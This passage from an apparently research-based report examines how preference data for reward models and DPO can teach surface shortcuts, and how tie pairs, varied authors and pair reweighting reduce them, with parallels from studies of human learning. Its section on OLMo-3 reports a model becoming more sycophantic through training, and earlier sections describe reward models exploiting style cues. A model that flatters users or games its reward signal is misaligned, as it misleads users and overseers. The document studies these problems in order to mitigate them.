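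Here $\alpha$ is the share of ordinary pairs in the training set, $v_o$ is the average squared surface difference in those pairs, and $v_t$ is the same average for the ties. The formula assumes that margins are small and that surface features vary equally and independently.

Suppose 30% of the pairs in the set are ties and $v_t$ is five times $v_o$. The limit is then $0.7/(0.7+1.5)$, or about 0.32, so at least two-thirds of the surface weight disappears. If the ties differ no more than the ordinary pairs do, the limit is 0.7. Making the ties more different can therefore help as much as adding more of them.

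The actual reduction can be much larger than the formula guarantees. In the earlier example, with half the pairs confounded and half equal in value, the formula guarantees only that the length weight falls by half, but the exact solution cuts it to one-eleventh. Length and candour tended to go together in that training set, so weight on candour could replace most of the weight on length in predicting which answer was preferred.

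The effect also appeared in the small neural network described earlier, whose accuracy on the reversed-cue test had stayed near 25% however many ordinary pairs it was trained on. When ties made up a quarter of a fairly large training set, its accuracy rose to about 70%. Ties made little visible difference in small training sets.

### The hotel experiment

Moya and colleagues also tested ties, which are pairs of hotels of nearly equal quality, in the hotel experiment described earlier, where irrelevant details such as lobby size were correlated with hotel quality. They added about 2,100 ties to the 5,000 ordinary pairs used to train the language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct.

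They made two versions of the ties. In an informative tie, one hotel, chosen at random, received the most attractive irrelevant details and the other received the least attractive. In an uninformative tie, the irrelevant details still correlated with quality, so two hotels of nearly equal quality also had similar details. A third version mixed the two.

| Accuracy on new pairs | Details favour the better hotel | Details unrelated to quality | Details favour the worse hotel |
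|---|---|---|---|
| No ties | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| Uninformative ties | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| One tie in ten informative | 91% | 84% | 82% |
| All ties informative | 92% | 83% | 87% |

The training sets with ties were larger, which could account for some of the improvement. The contrast in surface features evidently helped too, because reversed-cue accuracy was ten points higher with informative ties than with uninformative ones, which added just as much data. When Moya and colleagues varied the share of informative ties, the first 10% raised reversed-cue accuracy by 11 points, averaged over five runs. Accuracy then rose more slowly, reaching 86% when ties made up half the set.

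A model that ignored the irrelevant details would do equally well on all three tests, so the model with informative ties still relied on them somewhat. Oddly, it did worse when the details were unrelated to quality than when they pointed to the wrong hotel, possibly because every informative tie changed all the details together, from most attractive to least. A scorer can give the hotels in such ties equal scores by putting a positive weight on lobby size and a negative weight on number of employees, since the two effects cancel. When the details vary separately, those weights no longer cancel and would cause mistakes. If this is right, ties should vary surface features in different combinations, for example by pairing a short formal reply with a long casual one as well as with a long formal one.

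### Choosing the most useful ties

Training on a tie changes nothing if the model already gives both responses the same score. In *Selective Tie Learning*, published in October 2026, Moya and colleagues use this fact to pick ties from a larger pool. They first train a model on the ordinary pairs alone and use it to score both responses in every candidate tie. They keep the ties with the largest score differences, then return to the original starting point and train a new model on the ordinary pairs plus the selected ties.

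A large score difference makes a tie more useful because it strengthens the tie's push on the model and suggests that the responses differ in something the model relies on. Under a simplifying assumption about how the surface differences are distributed, the expected benefit of a tie with score difference $m$ is proportional to $m\tanh(m/2)$. A tie with a difference of 2 then has about twelve times the expected benefit of one with a difference of 0.5.

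Moya and colleagues also derived a more exact selection rule, which estimates how adding each tie would change the trained model. It requires much more computation but did not consistently do better than the simple rule.

The researchers tested selection on a new version of the hotel task, in which the model's response was a full profile of the recommended hotel, and on a task with emojis. The emoji task used real pairs of safe and unsafe responses, with the safe one always preferred. They inserted blue diamond emojis into both responses, usually putting more in the safe one. Each tie paired a safe response containing its diamonds with the same response without them. Both tasks had 5,000 ordinary pairs and a pool of 2,000 ties.

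| Reversed-cue accuracy | Hotels | Emojis |
|---|---|---|
| 500 ties chosen at random | 74.6% | 59.3% |
| 500 ties with the largest score differences | 92.1% | 68.4% |
| All 2,000 ties | 95.3% | 75.5% |

Without ties, the model chose the better hotel in only 30.5% of reversed-cue cases. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 64% in the earlier experiment because the task was different. On the new task, 300 selected ties did better than 750 random ones. In a single run with a larger model, Qwen3-4B, 500 selected ties gave 62.6% on hotels, compared with 27.2% for 500 random ones.

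High reversed-cue accuracy can also mean that a model has learned the opposite shortcut, such as favouring hotels with small lobbies. Moya and colleagues checked for this by testing the models on hotels whose irrelevant details were random, where a shortcut in either direction would cause mistakes. Models trained with the 500 selected ties scored 92.9% on this test and those trained with random ties scored 85.7%, so selection had not simply reversed the shortcut.

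Restarting from the original model mattered. When Moya and colleagues instead continued training the model that had already learned from the ordinary pairs, all 2,000 ties brought it to only 80.2% on the reversed-cue hotel test. For new pairs of equally good hotels, the average squared difference in score was 27 before the ties, 33 after continued training and 0.5 after restarting from the original model. Continued training improved accuracy, but the model still gave equally good hotels very different scores.

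Selection may not work as well on real data, because it could pick out mislabelled pairs. If one reply in a pair marked as a tie is better, a good model should score the two differently, so the rule will favour that pair. The ties in these experiments were equal by construction, so the experiments couldn't reveal this problem. A developer could have someone recheck the selected ties, which is much less work than rechecking the whole pool.

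### Ties made from answers to other questions

RRM, a method that Liu and colleagues published in 2025, makes neutral pairs without asking anyone to compare two good responses. It takes two responses written for other prompts, attaches them to the current prompt and labels them as a tie. For the prompt about the invoices, these might be a long reply about baking bread and a short one about train times. Neither helps the user, so the model has no reason to prefer the longer one. (Crome's equal-value pairs use the same idea.)

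RRM marks these pairs as ties with a soft label that in effect gives each response half a win. On average, this pushes a reward model in the same direction as a random label, since weighting both orders equally also gives $\sigma(m)-\tfrac12$. A developer doesn't need to know which surface features are a problem, because two unrelated responses will differ in many of them at once.

The two replies will also differ in features that should matter. The reply about bread might be clear and correct while the one about trains is muddled and wrong. Treating them as equal then penalises clarity and accuracy along with length. For this reason, the theory in *Selective Tie Learning* does not cover such pairs, and nobody has yet tested the paper's selection method on them. RRM improved on ordinary training in all six comparisons reported in the Crome experiments, but it also adds other kinds of pair,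 so the neutral pairs may not account for all of the improvement.

### Who decides that two replies are equal?

Except with pairs like RRM's, tie training depends on someone judging two responses equally good. Small random errors in this judgement do little harm. Moya and colleagues simulated ties whose responses differed slightly in quality but much more in surface features. Reliance on the surface features still fell sharply, though such ties also shrink the intended weights a little. The ties in the first hotel experiment were also only approximately equal.

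A consistent bias is more serious. Suppose a judge likes long replies and thinks 20 extra words make up for a loss of 0.2 in candour. The judge will then call two replies equal when the longer one is 0.2 less candid. If length is measured in units of 20 words, training on such pairs pulls the scorer towards

$$-0.2\,w_c + w_s = 0$$

so the length weight $w_s$ moves towards a fifth of the candour weight $w_c$ rather than towards zero. These ties can still help a scorer that relies on length more than the judge does, but they can't be expected to remove a bias that the judge shares.

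Asking the judge to choose the slightly better reply instead would not avoid the problem. When two replies are nearly equal, the judge's bias toward length is most likely to decide the choice, so the winners would tend to be longer, which would not happen with a coin flip.

When the surface feature is known, editing a reply is safer than asking judges whether two replies are equally good. For example, deleting the two sentences that describe the spreadsheet leaves a reply that is just as candid. But this covers only features the developer has thought of. For other features, the developer can ask a language model to change a reply in many ways without making it better or worse, but people then have to check the result, so this method relies on judges again.

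No published test of tie training has yet involved this difficulty in full. In both language-model studies, the researchers chose the surface features and controlled how strongly those features correlated with the better response. The models were also small, with one to four billion parameters. The emoji task comes closest to ordinary data because people had labelled the responses for safety, but its surface feature was artificial and easy to remove. Ties also lowered accuracy in that task on pairs like those in training, from 96.1% to 92.6% with the full pool. This drop is expected when a model stops using a cue that predicted the better response in those pairs.

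### Ties compared with opposed pairs

When a developer knows which surface feature is causing trouble, opposed pairs do more per example than ties. In an opposed pair about the invoices, the concise reply always wins. If the scorer rates the padded reply $m$ points higher, training on the pair pushes the length weight down with a strength of $\sigma(m)$. A tie with the same lead and the same difference in length pushes it down with an average strength of $\sigma(m) - \tfrac{1}{2}$.

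| Lead of the padded reply | Push from an opposed pair | Average push from a tie |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.49 |

Opposed pairs also raise the weight on candour, which ties never do directly. But too many opposed pairs lower the length weight too far, as in the earlier worked example, because each one still pushes it down when the two replies have equal scores (first row of the table). A tie stops pushing once the scores are equal, so a developer can add many ties with little risk, as long as enough ordinary pairs remain to teach candour.

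Ties can also correct preferences for features that nobody has identified. A developer who doesn't know that a model favours replies that open with a compliment, for example, can't write opposed pairs about compliments. But if only one reply opens with a compliment in some of the ties, the random labels will reduce the preference anyway. A sensible plan would be to use opposed pairs for the few surface features a developer can name and measure, and varied ties for the rest.

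### How far ties resemble human comparison

People and models both benefit from examples that differ in ways that don't matter. A person who reads one story about soldiers and another about a fire can tell that neither soldiers nor fire is essential to the solution. A scorer trained on a long and a short reply of equal quality learns to give length less weight. In both cases, the examples have to differ enough. Children learned less about the category from nearly identical examples, and the language model gained less from hotels with similar details, though probably for different reasons. The children seem to have noticed the wrong similarities, whereas training on similar hotels had little difference to penalise.

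Unlike the model in the linear analysis, people can learn from what two examples have in common. Gentner argues in *The Development of Relational Category Knowledge* that comparison draws attention to common relations people may not have noticed before. This is how the business students could learn a strategy by comparing two cases that never stated it. In the linear analysis, whatever two replies share cancels out, so the model learns nothing about candour from a tie between two candid replies.

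Two bad replies can therefore make as good a tie as two good ones. If neither reply notices the mistake and one is 20 words longer, the push on the length weight depends on the scores in the same way as it would for two good replies. But a person comparing the two bad replies could not learn from them what a candid reply looks like. An experiment could train one copy of a model on ties between good replies and another on ties between bad ones, keeping the surface differences and the ordinary pairs the same. If the copy trained on good replies became more candid than the other, the model would be learning from the content the two replies share, an effect the linear analysis leaves out.

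A developer who wants a model to learn from what good replies have in common could train it to imitate them directly, because imitation makes the model more likely to produce everything in a reply. This includes padding, so the examples would still need to vary in length.

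## Varying the pairs across the whole training set

Preference pairs need variety too, because a model learns from whatever the pairs have in common. A developer can check and approve every pair in a set that still teaches the wrong rule. Suppose that in every pair about a wrong total, the candid reply has the corrected figure in bold and the other reply has no bold text. A developer wouldn't reject any one pair for this, but across a thousand such pairs, a model could pick the preferred reply every time by choosing the one with bold text.

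Even a tiny difference between responses can become the rule a model learns if it runs in the same direction in every pair. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, trained a small Llama model with DPO on pairs in which the preferred response had three bold headings and the rejected one had two. Training raised the model's average from 5.9 headings per response to 81.1, because the model turned almost every word into a heading. Reversing the labels cut the average to 1.1, and pairs with three headings on each side left it nearly unchanged at 6.1.

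When Geng and colleagues trained the model only to imitate the three-heading responses, its average fell to 4.4 headings. DPO had evidently taught the model to use more headings rather than to use three. They wanted more headings in this experiment, but DPO would teach an unwanted feature in the same way.

### What to vary and what to hold fixed

School algebra is a good subject for studying which comparisons teach people most, because researchers can pair similar worked solutions in different ways. To solve 3(x + 1) = 15, most students first multiply out the bracket to get 3x + 3 = 15. A quicker way is to treat x + 1 as a single quantity and divide both sides by 3, which gives x + 1 = 5.

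In *Compared to what?*, Rittle-Johnson and Star (2009) randomly assigned 162 students aged about 13 to three groups. Over three lessons, each group studied 12 worked solutions, half using the usual method and half using a shortcut. The groups differed mainly in how the solutions were paired. The last column of the table gives the share of students who later used the least common of three shortcuts at least once.

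| Students compared | Same within a pair | Different within a pair | Used the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two methods | The equation | The method | 69% |
| Two kinds of equation | The method | The kind of equation | 52% |
| Two equivalent equations | The method and the kind of equation | Numbers and letters | 38% |

Students who compared two methods also understood the underlying concepts better than either other group, and they still did two weeks later. But they were no better at getting the right answer. On unfamiliar equations, the three groups scored 45%, 41% and 51%, in the order of the table, and the differences were not significant.

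The students' written explanations suggest why the pairing mattered. Students who compared methods often discussed which was more efficient, and those who did so more often tended to understand the concepts better. Students who compared equivalent equations often wrote about trivial differences, such as one equation using x and the other y.

Part of the advantage may have come from practice, since students in the methods group had to solve some practice problems in two ways and one of the later tests required the same. Practice can't easily explain their better understanding of concepts, though the questions printed beside the examples also differed between groups.

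An earlier experiment by Rittle-Johnson and Star tested whether seeing different methods is more useful when students can compare them side by side. In the experiment, 70 students studied two methods either on the same page or on separate pages (*Comparing pays off!*, Star, Kenyon and colleagues, 2010). Students who saw the methods together improved more at solving equations and at using different methods, but both groups made similar gains in conceptual knowledge.

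The best comparison also depends on what the learner already knows. In the 2009 experiment, 68% of students had used the usual method on a pretest and only 10% had used a shortcut, so most were comparing a familiar method with a new one. *Power of Comparison in Mathematics Instruction* (Rittle-Johnson, Star and Durkin, 2017) reviews five classroom experiments and concludes that comparing methods made students in general more flexible, but helped with concepts and procedures mainly among students who already had some relevant knowledge.

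A preference pair is like two solutions to the same equation, since both replies answer the same prompt and one is better. The algebra results therefore support keeping the prompt fixed within a pair and making the replies differ in something that matters. They also give some support for varying the prompts between pairs, because students who compared two kinds of equation learned to use shortcuts more widely than students who compared equivalent equations. For the invoice example, this would mean adding pairs about misread contracts and wrong dates rather than more pairs about columns of figures.

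### Does the order of the examples matter?

The order of examples can also affect how much people learn from them. In 2008, Nate Kornell and Robert Bjork showed people paintings by 12 artists. They presented some artists' paintings in blocks, one artist at a time, and mixed the other artists' paintings together. People were better at recognising new work by the artists whose paintings had been mixed, although most believed that the blocks had helped at least as much.

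Paulo Carvalho and Robert Goldstone found in 2014 that mixing examples from different categories helped more when the examples were all very similar, while grouping them by category helped more when they were dissimilar. One explanation is that people notice differences when neighbouring examples come from different categories, and shared features when they come from the same one. Differences are harder to find when the examples look alike, so mixing helps more.

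This finding is hard to apply to DPO because every preference pair already contains a better and a worse reply, and developers normally shuffle the pairs. In the linear analysis, the order of the pairs affects the path the weights take but not where they settle. A model trained on all the spreadsheets first and all the contracts afterwards might well lose some of what it learned from the spreadsheets. This risk of forgetting is a reason to shuffle, but it is unrelated to noticing differences.

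In *Learning Through Case Comparisons*, Alfieri, Nokes-Malach and Schunn (2013) combined the results of many experiments and found that comparing cases had a moderate average benefit of 0.50 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.56). If scores follow a bell curve, a typical learner who compared cases would do better than about 69% of learners who did not.

They examined 15 factors that might change the size of the effect, and four reliably did. Comparison helped more when learners looked for similarities, received a principle afterwards (the next section covers this timing), studied perceptual material, or were tested immediately. The experiments also differed in other ways, so some of these factors may not be causes. The benefit of looking for similarities is the hardest to reproduce with DPO, because whatever the two replies in a pair share largely cancels out of the loss.

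### Letting a larger model write every winner

For models, the most important source of variety may be who writes the responses. The cheapest way to make a large preference set is to have a larger model write every preferred response and a smaller one write every rejected response. The developer needs no judge, because the larger model's response automatically counts as better.

Geng and colleagues argue that this works even if neither model is as good as the one being trained. According to their delta learning hypothesis, a model can learn from the difference in quality between two responses and become better than both. They tested this on Tülu 3, an eight-billion-parameter model whose developers had used responses from many strong models and had GPT-4o grade them. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but took the winners from a model with three billion parameters and the losers from one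 with 1.5 billion.

The average score on 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original preference data. Using the same two models to write pairs for OLMo 2, another open model, raised its average from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 for its original data. The size rule matched GPT-4o's judgement on 80.5% of the Tülu pairs.

Geng and colleagues prove a version of the hypothesis for a simple linear classifier. Training moves the classifier along the difference between the two models that supply the answers. Part of that difference points towards the correct rule, because one model is more accurate. The rest reflects the two models' errors, which do the most harm when they reinforce errors that the classifier already makes. This should rarely happen in a model with very many parameters, where two unrelated directions are almost at right angles. However, language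 models share many habits, such as writing more than they need to, so their errors may be related.

### How well a single cue predicts the winner

*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) shows how to calculate the risk from using only two models. The calculation gives how often someone could pick the winner from one cue alone, where the cue is something a response either has or lacks, such as bold text.

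Let $a$ be the share of pairs in which only the winner shows the cue, and $b$ the share in which only the loser does. Someone who always picks the response with the cue will be right in the share $a$, wrong in the share $b$, and has to guess in the remaining pairs. The accuracy is therefore

$$a + \tfrac12(1-a-b) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12(a-b)$$

Now let $p$ be the rate at which the winners' author shows the cue, and $q$ the rate for the losers' author. Pairs in which both responses show it add equally to both rates, so $a-b = p-q$. If losers show the cue more often, one can pick the response without it instead, which gives the general formula:

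$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,|p-q|$$

Curci and colleagues prove this for responses written independently of each other. The derivation above doesn't need that assumption, so the formula also applies when one response is an edited copy of the other.

Suppose that the larger model uses bold text in 80% of its responses and the smaller one in 30%. If they write independently, the pairs divide as follows:

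| Which response has bold text | Share of pairs | Correct picks from bold text alone |
|---|---|---|
| Only the winner | 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% | 56% |
| Only the loser | 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% | 0% |
| Both | 0.8 × 0.3 = 24% | 12% |
| Neither | 0.2 × 0.7 = 14% | 7% |
| Total | 100% | 75% |

The formula also gives 75%, which is 50% plus half of the 50-point gap. More data from these two models would not change this figure. In the linear analysis, $p-q$ is the average surface difference, so the formula measures mean bias but does not detect leakage.

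An average can also hide a strong cue. Suppose the larger model uses bold text in 80% of its mathematics answers and 30% of its coding answers, while the smaller model uses it in 30% and 80%. On an equal mix of the two subjects, both models average 55%. Yet bold text still identifies the winner 75% of the time within each subject, because the winner is more likely to use it in mathematics and less likely to use it in coding. A model trained on these pairs can tell mathematics from coding, so it can learn a different shortcut for each.

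Using more models helps if their habits differ. If three model pairings supply equal numbers of comparison pairs and have gaps of 50, −40 and 5 percentage points, the average gap is 5 points and the cue is right only 52.5% of the time. But if better models generally use more bold text, most gaps will have the same sign and adding models will not remove the cue.

A developer with only two models can still balance the set. In half of the pairs about invoices, the larger model writes the candid reply and the smaller one writes the reply that endorses the mistake. In the other half, they swap roles. Winners and losers then both have bold text 55% of the time, as long as telling a model to be candid or to endorse the mistake doesn't affect its formatting. With this method, the larger model can no longer always write the winning reply.

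### Two authors or many?

Curci and colleagues tested their argument on the preference data for OLMo2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. Many models had written the original responses, and a language model had ranked those responses. The researchers kept the prompts and made five new versions of the dataset, each with responses from one larger and one smaller model.

Before training, OLMo2-1B averaged 38.75% on four benchmarks. Training on the original data raised that average by 4.8 points. The five single-couple versions lowered it by 0.1 points on average, and the best of them raised it by 0.7.

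This comparison changes two things at once, because the original data had both more authors and a judge. Curci and colleagues therefore made two sets with several authors and no judge, and trained four other models on them. One set mixed responses from seven models in the earlier experiment. The other used responses from nine models, which they ranked by benchmark score and divided into three tiers. The response from the higher tier always counted as better. The table gives the change in average score on seven benchmarks, in percentage points.

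| Model trained | One couple of authors (average) | Seven authors | Nine authors | Original data with judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | +0.55 | +0.79 | +1.45 | +3.18 |
| Gemma2-2B | +0.82 | +1.21 | +2.00 | +3.83 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | +0.15 | +0.11 | +0.54 | +2.64 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.14 | +0.49 | +0.06 | +0.52 |

Using nine authors helped three of the four models, but much less than the original data did. Much of the improvement was in following instructions. Qwen1.5-4B gained 9.1 points on the instruction-following benchmark and lost 3.1 on school mathematics. Nine authors may have helped more than seven because the middle-tier models wrote winners in some pairs and losers in others. In the seven-author set, each author wrote only winners or only losers, so its habits could still help predict the label.

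The single-couple sets did contain strong cues. When Qwen3 models wrote the responses, the winner was longer in about 82% of pairs, compared with 55% in the original data. OLMo2 responses showed no such length bias, but formatting often distinguished winners from losers. On school mathematics problems, a simple classifier that used only 11 features such as bold text and numbered lists scored a random winner above a random loser 83% of the time. During training, models learned to rank the single-couple pairs much more accurately than the original ones, but their benchmark results did not improve to match.

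This evidence fits the explanation that the models learned the authors' habits, but it is indirect because Curci and colleagues did not remove the cues from a set and train on it again. They considered this impractical because the relevant cues vary by subject and nobody can list them all in advance.

It is unclear why Geng and colleagues got such good results from two authors. Their headline figure came from the best of three couples, and the other two couples raised Tülu's average to 61.1 and 59.3. Choosing the best couple can't be the whole explanation, since none of the five couples in the later study came close to matching the original data on OLMo2-1B. The two studies also used different authors and mostly trained different models, so some couples may have habits that do less harm to a particular model. A developer who wants to use only two authors should at least try several couples.

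Combining existing datasets is another way to get more variety. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, selected pairs from five public preference sets. Their mixture was 30% smaller than the best of the five and gave better results on key benchmarks. But they also removed poor prompts and doubtful labels, so the improvement may come more from quality than from variety.

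### A trait that appears in no single pair

The formula helps only with cues that someone can count. The OLMo-3-7B results described earlier are more worrying, because the model became more sycophantic after training on pairs with no overt sycophancy. The winning responses in those pairs came from a more sycophantic model than the losing responses did.

Blank and colleagues repeated the training with 15 pairings of authors from three model families. The more sycophantic the winners' author was relative to the losers' author, the more sycophantic the trained model became. The logarithm of the ratio between the two authors' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates. Larger models tend to be more sycophantic, so other differences between large and small models might explain part of this relationship.

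The researchers also checked whether winners agreed with users more often than losers did. Winners expressed agreement slightly less often, in 5.9% of cases compared with 6.4% for losers. When only one response in a pair accepted a user's false claim, that response won in only 10.6% of cases. Someone who checked these pairs for sycophancy would have concluded that, if anything, they discouraged it.

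Blank and colleagues also could not find a small group of pairs that caused the sycophancy. They identified the most suspicious pairs with a method that had worked for another unwanted behaviour, but removing up to 60,000 of them did not reduce sycophancy. With OLMo's normal settings, training on 25,000 pairs chosen for their apparent link to sycophancy made the model no more sycophantic than training on 25,000 random pairs, and with other settings it made the model at most slightly more so. The effect seems to come from a faint difference spread across the whole set.

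The contrast between winners and losers matters here too. Training the model to imitate the winners, without using the losers, produced less than half the increase. Six other methods that contrast good and bad responses raised sycophancy at least as much as DPO did.

Using responses from more models reduced the problem but did not remove it. In about half of OLMo 3's preference data, GPT-4.1 chose the winning and losing responses from those of 23 models. Training on this half alone increased sycophancy less than half as much as training on the full set. Some increase is expected, because a judge that picks the better response will often pick one from a larger, more sycophantic model. Blank and colleagues suggest choosing models with similar rates of sycophancy, which requires testing the models as well as reading their responses.

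### Giving less weight to cue-sensitive pairs

A developer who already has a large preference set may not be able to change who wrote it. *DynaCF* instead changes how much each pair counts while a reward model trains. It applies the restyling test described earlier, stripping headings, flattery or repetition from the winner. If the winner's lead over the loser changes a lot or disappears, the pair gets less weight, down to a minimum of a tenth.

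In the invoice example, this can change the balance of the set. Suppose there are three confounded pairs for every opposed pair, so that length alone picks the winner 75% of the time. If the reward model relies on length, removing the padding from the winner of a confounded pair will sharply change its lead over the loser. The winner of an opposed pair has no padding to remove, so that pair keeps its full weight. If that cuts the weight of each confounded pair to a third, the two kinds count equally and length no longer predicts the winner. But if every pair is confounded, lowering all the weights leaves length as good a cue as before.

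The method improved two reward models trained on HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences. On the hard part of the RM-Bench benchmark, where the worse response tends to have the more attractive style, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 50.0% for a model with four billion parameters and from 49.8% to 54.4% for one with eight billion. Accuracy on the easy part hardly changed. Guessing would give 50%, so both models probably still relied heavily on style.

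Recalculating the pair weights throughout training gave the best results, with about 12% overhead. When the smaller model's pair weights were instead set from scores calculated before training and then kept fixed, its accuracy on the hard part fell to 38.5%, which is worse than giving every pair equal weight. An untrained reward model has not yet learned any shortcuts from the data, so its scores are a poor guide to which pairs will later encourage one.

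### Which findings about people fit these results?

Of the lessons from human learning, the need for variety best matches the results from language models. Students who compared nearly identical equations learned less about when to use a shortcut, and models usually learned a little more from several authors than from two. Variety probably helps for different reasons in the two cases. It seems to help people see what several examples have in common, whereas for a model it makes the authors' habits less useful for predicting the winner of each pair.

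This difference affects what a developer should vary. A person might learn candour better from examples about invoices, contracts and dates than from invoices alone. A model could train on all three subjects and still learn to prefer bold text if the candid reply always had it. The prompts in the OLMo2-1B experiment covered mathematics, coding and instruction following, but that variety did not make up for having only two authors.

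In *DynaCF*, how much weight a pair should get depended on the state of the reward model. This is a looser parallel to the finding that a comparison's value depends on what students already know. None of these experiments compared mixed with blocked training, so they provide no evidence for or against the findings on order.

A stricter test would compare two sets of pairs about candour, one covering a single kind of task and the other covering many. Both sets would have the same average feature differences, and both would be balanced so that length, formatting and every other measured cue predict the winner only half the time. According to the linear analysis, the two sets should teach candour equally well. If the more varied set worked better on an entirely new kind of task, variety would have a benefit that the research on people predicts but the average feature differences don't capture.

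## Explaining the distinction before, during or after the comparison

Varying the pairs removes wrong rules one by one, but a teacher can also state the right rule. The timing seems to matter, since in the experiments that Alfieri and colleagues combined, comparing cases helped people more if they received the principle afterwards. A developer can also choose when to explain a distinction, because a language model can train on any text. An explanation of candour could go into documents the model trains on before the preference pairs, into the replies themselves, or into notes attached to the labels.

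### Lectures that follow the cases

In *A Time for Telling*, Schwartz and Bransford (1998) argued that a lecture works best for people who have already noticed the differences it explains. For example, football coaches at a clinic can learn a lot from a successful coach's talk because they know the problems it addresses. Novices lack that experience and tend to memorise what they hear.

To give students some of that experience, Schwartz and Bransford had them analyse simplified results from classic memory experiments. In one experiment, six people had listed what happens on a visit to the doctor. Five mentioned reading a magazine and one mentioned following the nurse. Students looked for such patterns and graphed them, without any hint of what they meant. They then heard a lecture or read a text that explained the patterns, for instance that people best remember the typical steps of a familiar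 event.

About a week later, the students read about a new experiment in which people would try to recall a passage about washing clothes after seeing it with or without its title. The students predicted the results and earned a point for each taught concept they applied correctly.

In the first study, 21 undergraduates analysed one set of cases and read about another set, for which the graphs were already drawn. They then heard a lecture that covered both sets. In their predictions, they mostly used concepts from the cases they had analysed. They averaged 93% on true-or-false questions and did well on both sets, so an ordinary quiz would not have shown the difference.

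The second study compared analysing cases with summarising a chapter, a common school assignment. Each of 18 graduate students analysed cases on one topic before reading a chapter about it, and read and summarised a chapter on the other topic. The graphs from the analysis covered about as many concepts as the summaries and, by the students' estimates, took about as long. Analysis still led to more correct predictions. Students had a 44% chance of using a concept even when they had missed its pattern in the cases, compared with 26% for a concept they had written about in a summary.

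In the third study, 36 students spent equal time in one of three ways:

| First session (80 minutes) | Second session (30 minutes) | Share of possible predictions made |
|---|---|---|
| Analysed the cases | Heard the lecture | 43.8% |
| Analysed the cases | Analysed them again | 16.7% |
| Summarised a chapter | Heard the lecture | 14.6% |

With four concepts and 12 students per group, these percentages amount to 21, 8 and 7 correct predictions out of 48. The groups were small, but the gap is wide, and students needed both the cases and the explanation to reach the higher score.

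None of the three studies tested whether a lecture works better before or after the case analysis, because no group heard the lecture first. John Sweller, a psychologist who favours explicit teaching, also objected that the groups in this line of work differed in several ways at once, so nobody could tell which difference mattered.

### The crowded clowns

Schwartz, Chase and colleagues (2011), in *Practicing Versus Inventing With Contrasting Cases*, answered part of this objection by giving every student the same cases. Their first experiment taught density to 128 students aged about 13 or 14, using a worksheet about three companies that send clowns to events by bus. Each company had two buses of different sizes and packed both equally tightly, with one clown per compartment at one company, two at another and three at the third. Two of the buses held the same number of clowns but differed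 in size, so students could not tell how crowded a bus was just by counting clowns.

Half of the students first learned the formula for density from a page with a worked example, then applied it to each company. The other half had to invent a "crowdedness index", using the same method to give each company a single number. This second group did three more tasks of this kind, on density and speed, before anyone told them the formulas.

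The day after the clown task, everyone redrew the worksheet from memory. Schwartz and colleagues counted how often a company's two buses had the same ratio of clowns to compartments in these drawings, even if it was not the original ratio. They also counted incidental details such as the clowns' features and the wheels. Later tests included routine word problems and two unfamiliar topics that also depend on a ratio.

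| Average score | Told the formula first | Invented an index first |
|---|---|---|
| Ratios in the redrawn worksheet | 52.3% | 75.5% |
| Incidental details in the redrawn worksheet | 31.3% | 27.1% |
| Word problems on density and speed | 75.2% | 70.1% |
| Using a ratio to describe pressure | 13.8% | 35.2% |
| Using a ratio to describe the stiffness of trampolines, three weeks after the lessons | 23.0% | 53.5% |

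The groups did not differ significantly on incidental details or word problems. So the students who learned the formula first had paid attention and could use the formula, but they were less likely to notice the ratio in the clown worksheet or to look for one elsewhere. About a fifth of them added the formula when they redrew the worksheet, although it wasn't on the original, and they reproduced the ratios no better than the rest of their group.

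They had also heard a lecture that pointed out the ratio in the clown worksheet and its importance in physics. The inventing group was already ahead on the pressure test, which it took before hearing this lecture.

A second experiment with 120 students gave similar results. Videos showed that pairs of students who were inventing an index switched their attention between companies about 20 times on average, compared with six times for pairs who had the formula. The students with the formula mostly dealt with one company at a time. They also got more of the worksheet answers right, 92% against 85%, so judging the two methods by performance during the lessons would have favored the one that transferred less well.

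### Looking for one account of all the cases

The students with the formula could do each problem without comparing the companies. But comparing may not be enough, since a student could list every difference between the buses without finding the rule that covers them all.

Shemwell, Chase and Schwartz (2014), in *Seeking the general explanation*, studied college students who used a computer simulation to learn Faraday's law, which relates a changing magnetic field to the voltage it produces. Some students looked for one explanation that covered several cases, while others tested and revised their hypotheses one after another. The first group gave better explanations and did better on tests of mathematical understanding and of transfer to similar problems. Unless prompted to look for a general explanation, students tended to treat each case separately.

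The publication list on *Inventive Learning*, a page from Schwartz's AAALab at Stanford, describes a more direct test of comparison. Middle-school students all worked with the same simulated cases of objects flying through the air. Those who had to invent a single general explanation learned more than those who had to compare and contrast the cases. The comparing students mostly recorded separate surface features on their worksheets. They noticed that the cases varied but did not try to explain why.

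The same idea helped in a large physics course. Kuo and Wieman (2015), in *The Benefit of Seeking a General Rule for Learning from Analogy*, gave 231 students an analogy for a physical principle. Those who used the analogy to work out a general rule improved 15% more on a test right after the exercise than those who applied it case by case.

These results suggest that it is better to ask people who design or check preference pairs for one rule that picks the winner in every pair than to ask only how two replies differ. When asked how two replies about the invoices differ, they can stop at "right" and "wrong". If they have to write a rule, they will find that "contradict the user" fails on the pairs where the user's total is correct.

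A linear scorer uses the same weights for every pair, so in a limited sense training it is always a search for a single account of them. A large network has enough parameters to fit many pairs separately, so fitting them depends less on a common rule. None of these classroom studies involved training a network, so the comparison with students is an inference.

### Did inventing help, or waiting for the formula?

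In the clown experiments, one group invented its own method and also received the formula later, so its advantage could have come from the effort of inventing, from the chance to compare the companies before hearing the answer, or from both. Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge that they did not isolate these factors.

One way to separate the effect of inventing from the effect of comparing cases is to have some students study a finished solution to the inventing task, then teach everyone the same lesson. Researchers at the University of Freiburg did this with 42 student teachers who were learning to evaluate pupils' study strategies, according to TIE's summary for teachers at international schools. Student teachers who invented criteria became more curious and more aware of gaps in their knowledge, but those who studied a finished solution learned more.

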